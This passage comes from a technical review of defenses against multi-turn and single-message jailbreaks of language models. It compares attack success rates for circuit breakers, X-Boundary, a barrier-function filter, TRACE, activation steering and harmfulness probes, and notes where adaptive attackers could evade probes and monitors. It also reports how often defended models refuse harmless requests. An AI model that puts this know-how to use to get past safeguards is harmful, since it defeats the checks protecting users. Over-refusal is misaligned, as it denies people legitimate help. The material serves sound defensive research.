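It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from rerouting. Lu and colleagues also gave Llama-3 ordinary refusal training on ActorAttack's conversations. ActorAttack then succeeded 19.5 percent of the time, RedQueen 0.5 percent and Crescendo 8.0 percent, about the same as with rerouting. So for Llama-3, at least, the improvement seems to come mainly from having relevant data. However, the refusal-trained model refused harmless questions even more often than the rerouted one, including 57.3 percent of those in PHTest. On Mistral, refusal training did clearly worse than rerouting. ActorAttack succeeded 37.5 percent of the time after refusal training and 15.0 percent after rerouting.

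### How hard the multi-turn test was

All three attacks on X-Boundary were automated, and two of them couldn't adapt to the model's replies. ActorAttack used test conversations written in advance, and RedQueen filled in fixed templates. ActorAttack also produced the new training data, so its result mostly measures resistance to an attack type seen in training.

The remaining attack, Crescendo, does react. Every Crescendo rate in the paper is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests the team tried 50 requests. The drop from 18 to 10 percent would then be a difference of four requests, and the 95 percent margin of error on the 10 percent figure would be about 8 percentage points either way.

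The team's version of Crescendo, which used GPT-3.5-turbo to write the messages, was also rather weak. It succeeded on 34 percent of requests against the undefended Llama-3, while Bullwinkel and colleagues got 64.2 percent against the same model, and Zhang and colleagues got about 60 percent on a much larger set of requests. A stronger Crescendo would probably succeed more than 10 percent of the time against X-Boundary.

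A difference in attacker strength may also explain why the two studies disagree about ordinary rerouting, since a defense often looks better against a weaker attacker. In Lu and colleagues' test, RR with the original data cut Crescendo's success rate by 47 percent, but Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a cut of about 16 percent. Lu and colleagues had also trained their own rerouted models, which may have differed from the published one. Both samples are small, so the gap could be partly chance.

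For single messages, Lu and colleagues report results only for undisguised requests, on which the success rate fell from 11.7 percent to 1.3 percent. They didn't test GCG, PAIR or prefilling, so readers can't tell from the paper whether the changes left RR's protection against those attacks intact.

X-Boundary also worked on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. It was about as robust as rerouting with the same harmful data, but its average refusal rate on harmless questions was 7.8 percent, compared with 47.8 percent for rerouting and 4.8 percent for the undefended model.

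Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, were harder to defend. On a version of Llama-8B trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, rerouting had little effect. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 83.5 to 77.5 percent, and undisguised requests still succeeded 52.8 percent of the time. X-Boundary lowered these rates to 34.0 and 13.3 percent. A recipe tuned on ordinary chat models may therefore not transfer to reasoning models. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have a different representation space, but they don't test this.

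### Filters and reasoning over the whole conversation

In *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, Hu, Robey and Liu (2025) used a separate filter that reads the conversation and can block a message before the model receives it. Unlike the other defenses in this section, the filter does not act on the model's activations.

An off-the-shelf program first turns each message and reply into a vector that summarizes its meaning. A small network then keeps a running state of the conversation:

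*x*_k = *f*(*x*_{k−1}, *u*_k)

where *u*_k is the vector for the user's *k*-th message and *x*_{k−1} is the state before it. A second network estimates how a judge would score the resulting exchange on a scale with several safe grades and an unsafe one. The filter uses the difference

*h* = *P*(unsafe) − *P*(likeliest safe grade)

and lets the message through only if *h* is below −η, where η is a safety margin. Suppose η is 0.1. Early in a conversation, the probabilities might be 0.20 for unsafe and 0.60 for the likeliest safe grade, so *h* is −0.40 and the message passes. A few turns later they might be 0.42 and 0.45. Then *h* is −0.03 and the filter blocks the message, even though the unsafe grade is still slightly less likely.

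The idea behind a neural barrier function (NBF) comes from control theory, in which engineers try to prove that a machine will never leave a safe region. The NBF takes the worst value of *h* over every message the user might plausibly send next, so the filter can catch a conversation before it reaches the harmful request. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if this function stays below zero. However, the proof covers the conversation as their networks predict it, so it applies to a real model only as far as those predictions are correct. To train the function, Hu and colleagues also had to assume that the messages in recorded attacks were the worst ones possible.

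Hu and colleagues report that the filter beat several other defenses. An outside test was less kind. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, ran seven automated multi-turn attacks against it on 120 harmful requests, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model behind the filter. They also tested two models trained on attack conversations, Red-Queen-Guard and X-Guard, and their own defense, TRACE. The results are in percent:

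| | Undefended | NBF | Red-Queen-Guard | X-Guard | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 90.8 | 85.8 | 30.8 | 58.3 | 20.8 |
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 28.3 | 14.2 |
| ActorAttack | 45.0 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 4.2 |
| Chain of Attack | 98.3 | 87.4 | 45.8 | 79.2 | 21.7 |
| ICON | 86.7 | 7.5 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 1.7 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 80.8 | 74.2 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| AMA | 48.3 | 31.7 | 28.3 | 23.3 | 19.2 |
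| Average success | 74.9 | 50.6 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 14.5 |
| Harmless PHTest requests answered | 93.2 | 82.5 | 71.1 | 83.3 | 93.0 |

The filter nearly stopped ActorAttack and ICON but barely affected X-Teaming, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door. Tests on only the first two would have made it look excellent. Training on conversations gave no general protection either. X-Teaming broke X-Guard on 58.3 percent of requests, even though both come from the same paper, and ICON broke Red-Queen-Guard almost as often as it broke the undefended model. X-Boundary's results may also overstate its protection, because its developers tried only three attacks.

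TRACE did best by having the model reason about the conversation before each answer. The model lists signs of manipulation, compares an innocent reading of the user's intent with a hostile one, and scores the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. It then answers, answers cautiously or refuses. Miah and colleagues trained it on 4,000 conversations from five attacks, and on harmless conversations about ordinary and sensitive subjects. Those five attacks succeeded on an average of 12.5 percent of requests, while two attacks left out of training, Foot-in-the-Door and AMA, succeeded on about 20 percent. The trained model answered nearly as many harmless PHTest requests as the undefended model.

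These are the developers' own results for TRACE, which is weakest against repeated attempts. In a separate test, AutoDAN-Turbo, a program that sends single messages, succeeded on 11.7 percent of the requests within three attempts and 38.3 percent within ten. If every request were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the expected rate after ten attempts would be about 34 percent, based on the first figure. The measured rate is slightly higher, so there's no sign that success was leveling off. Miah and colleagues also concede that an attacker who knew which signs the model detects could try to avoid them, but they didn't test such an attacker.

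The evaluation measures the attacker's effort, which most of these papers leave out. For an attack that uses an average of *b* turns or attempts per request, the effort per success is *b*/ASR, which is then divided by the effort per success against the undefended model. TRACE multiplied the effort by 5.2 for Crescendo and by about 122 for ICON, while NBF multiplied it by only 1.2 for X-Teaming.

### Steering the activations of a running model

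Developers can also correct a model's activations while it generates text, instead of retraining it. Two recent studies tested this method, called activation steering, against attackers who took the defense into account.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) describes a method that learns to correct the activations that jailbreaks produce. Its developers ran GCG with the steering switched on to search for suffixes that worked despite it. In a stronger version, the search also had access to the function that guides the steering and looked for suffixes on which the correction would be weakest. Both attacks succeeded more often than ordinary GCG did against the defended model, but less often than attacks on the undefended model. This is a better test than a fixed set of attacks, but it still searches only for a suffix to one message, whereas the human red-teamers had changed their whole approach.

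*BarrierSteer* (2026) compares circuit breakers with two steering methods and finds that circuit breakers do worse under both fixed and adaptive attacks. Its own method learns boundaries in the model's activation space and steers activations away from the harmful side. Operators can adjust the steering strength without retraining. Stronger steering reduced the success rate of fixed HarmBench attacks to zero and often helped against adaptive ones, but the paper recommends weaker steering where ordinary usefulness matters more.

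### Probes in place of rerouting

In the circuit-breaker paper, Zou and colleagues had already tried an alternative that leaves the model unchanged. They trained harmfulness probes on the same two sets of text they used for rerouting. For Llama-3, the probe reads the final layer at every token of the answer. If it flags any token, the system stops the answer and shows a refusal instead.

They tried a linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, and an MLP probe, a small neural network with two hidden layers. They set the threshold so that the model with a probe refused about as many harmless WildChat requests as the rerouted model, 6.2 percent. The attack success rates on Llama-3, in percent, were:

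| | Undefended | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Manual | 8.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| Input embedding | 80.4 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 9.6 |
| Average | 32.6 | 9.0 | 6.8 | 3.1 |

RR did better in every row, but the MLP probe cut successful attacks by about four fifths without changing the model. On Mistral the two were closer, with average attack success rates of 14.3 percent for the probe and 11.2 percent for RR, and the probe did better against the manual and embedding attacks.

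The probe performed worst on undisguised requests, where it stopped about half of the harmful answers, compared with 80 percent of those that GCG obtained. A likely reason is that the requests Llama-3 answers without an attack are less blatant, and their answers look more like ordinary text.

Stopping an answer at the first flagged token makes a probe sensitive, but the probe must make very few errors because every token is another chance for a false flag. Llama-3 already refused 2.2 percent of the WildChat requests, which left room for the probe to add about 4 points. For answers of 300 tokens, that allows roughly one false flag per 7,000 tokens if the errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, which loosens the limit somewhat.

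Monitoring has practical advantages for a company that hosts its own model. The company can retrain a probe without retraining the model, and can show the user a clear refusal instead of gibberish. Monitoring doesn't protect open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the probe.

Zou and colleagues also suggest combining a probe with rerouting. If the two missed harmful answers independently, the average attack success rate on Llama-3 would be about 6.8 × 3.1/32.6, or 0.6 percent. If every answer that got past rerouting also got past the probe, the rate would stay at 3.1 percent. The second case may be closer because both methods learn from the same examples. The combination could also refuse more harmless requests than either method alone.

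Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the attackers in this test didn't know about the probe, and say that adversarial attacks can generally defeat probes easily. An attacker with access to the weights could search for inputs that also keep the probe's score low, so the 6.8 percent can't be compared with a result against an adaptive attacker.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used almost the same probe, an MLP on the final layer, on the undefended Llama-3 and found that a long conversation makes a harmful answer look harmless to the probe. A monitor trained only on single exchanges is therefore likely to miss some of the harmful answers that rerouting misses.

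Zou and colleagues' system might catch some of the five conversations, because it stops an answer if its probe flags even one token, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the share of tokens that looked harmful. But the system has to use a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. Running the probe on the five conversations, with the threshold set on WildChat, would show whether it would have stopped them.
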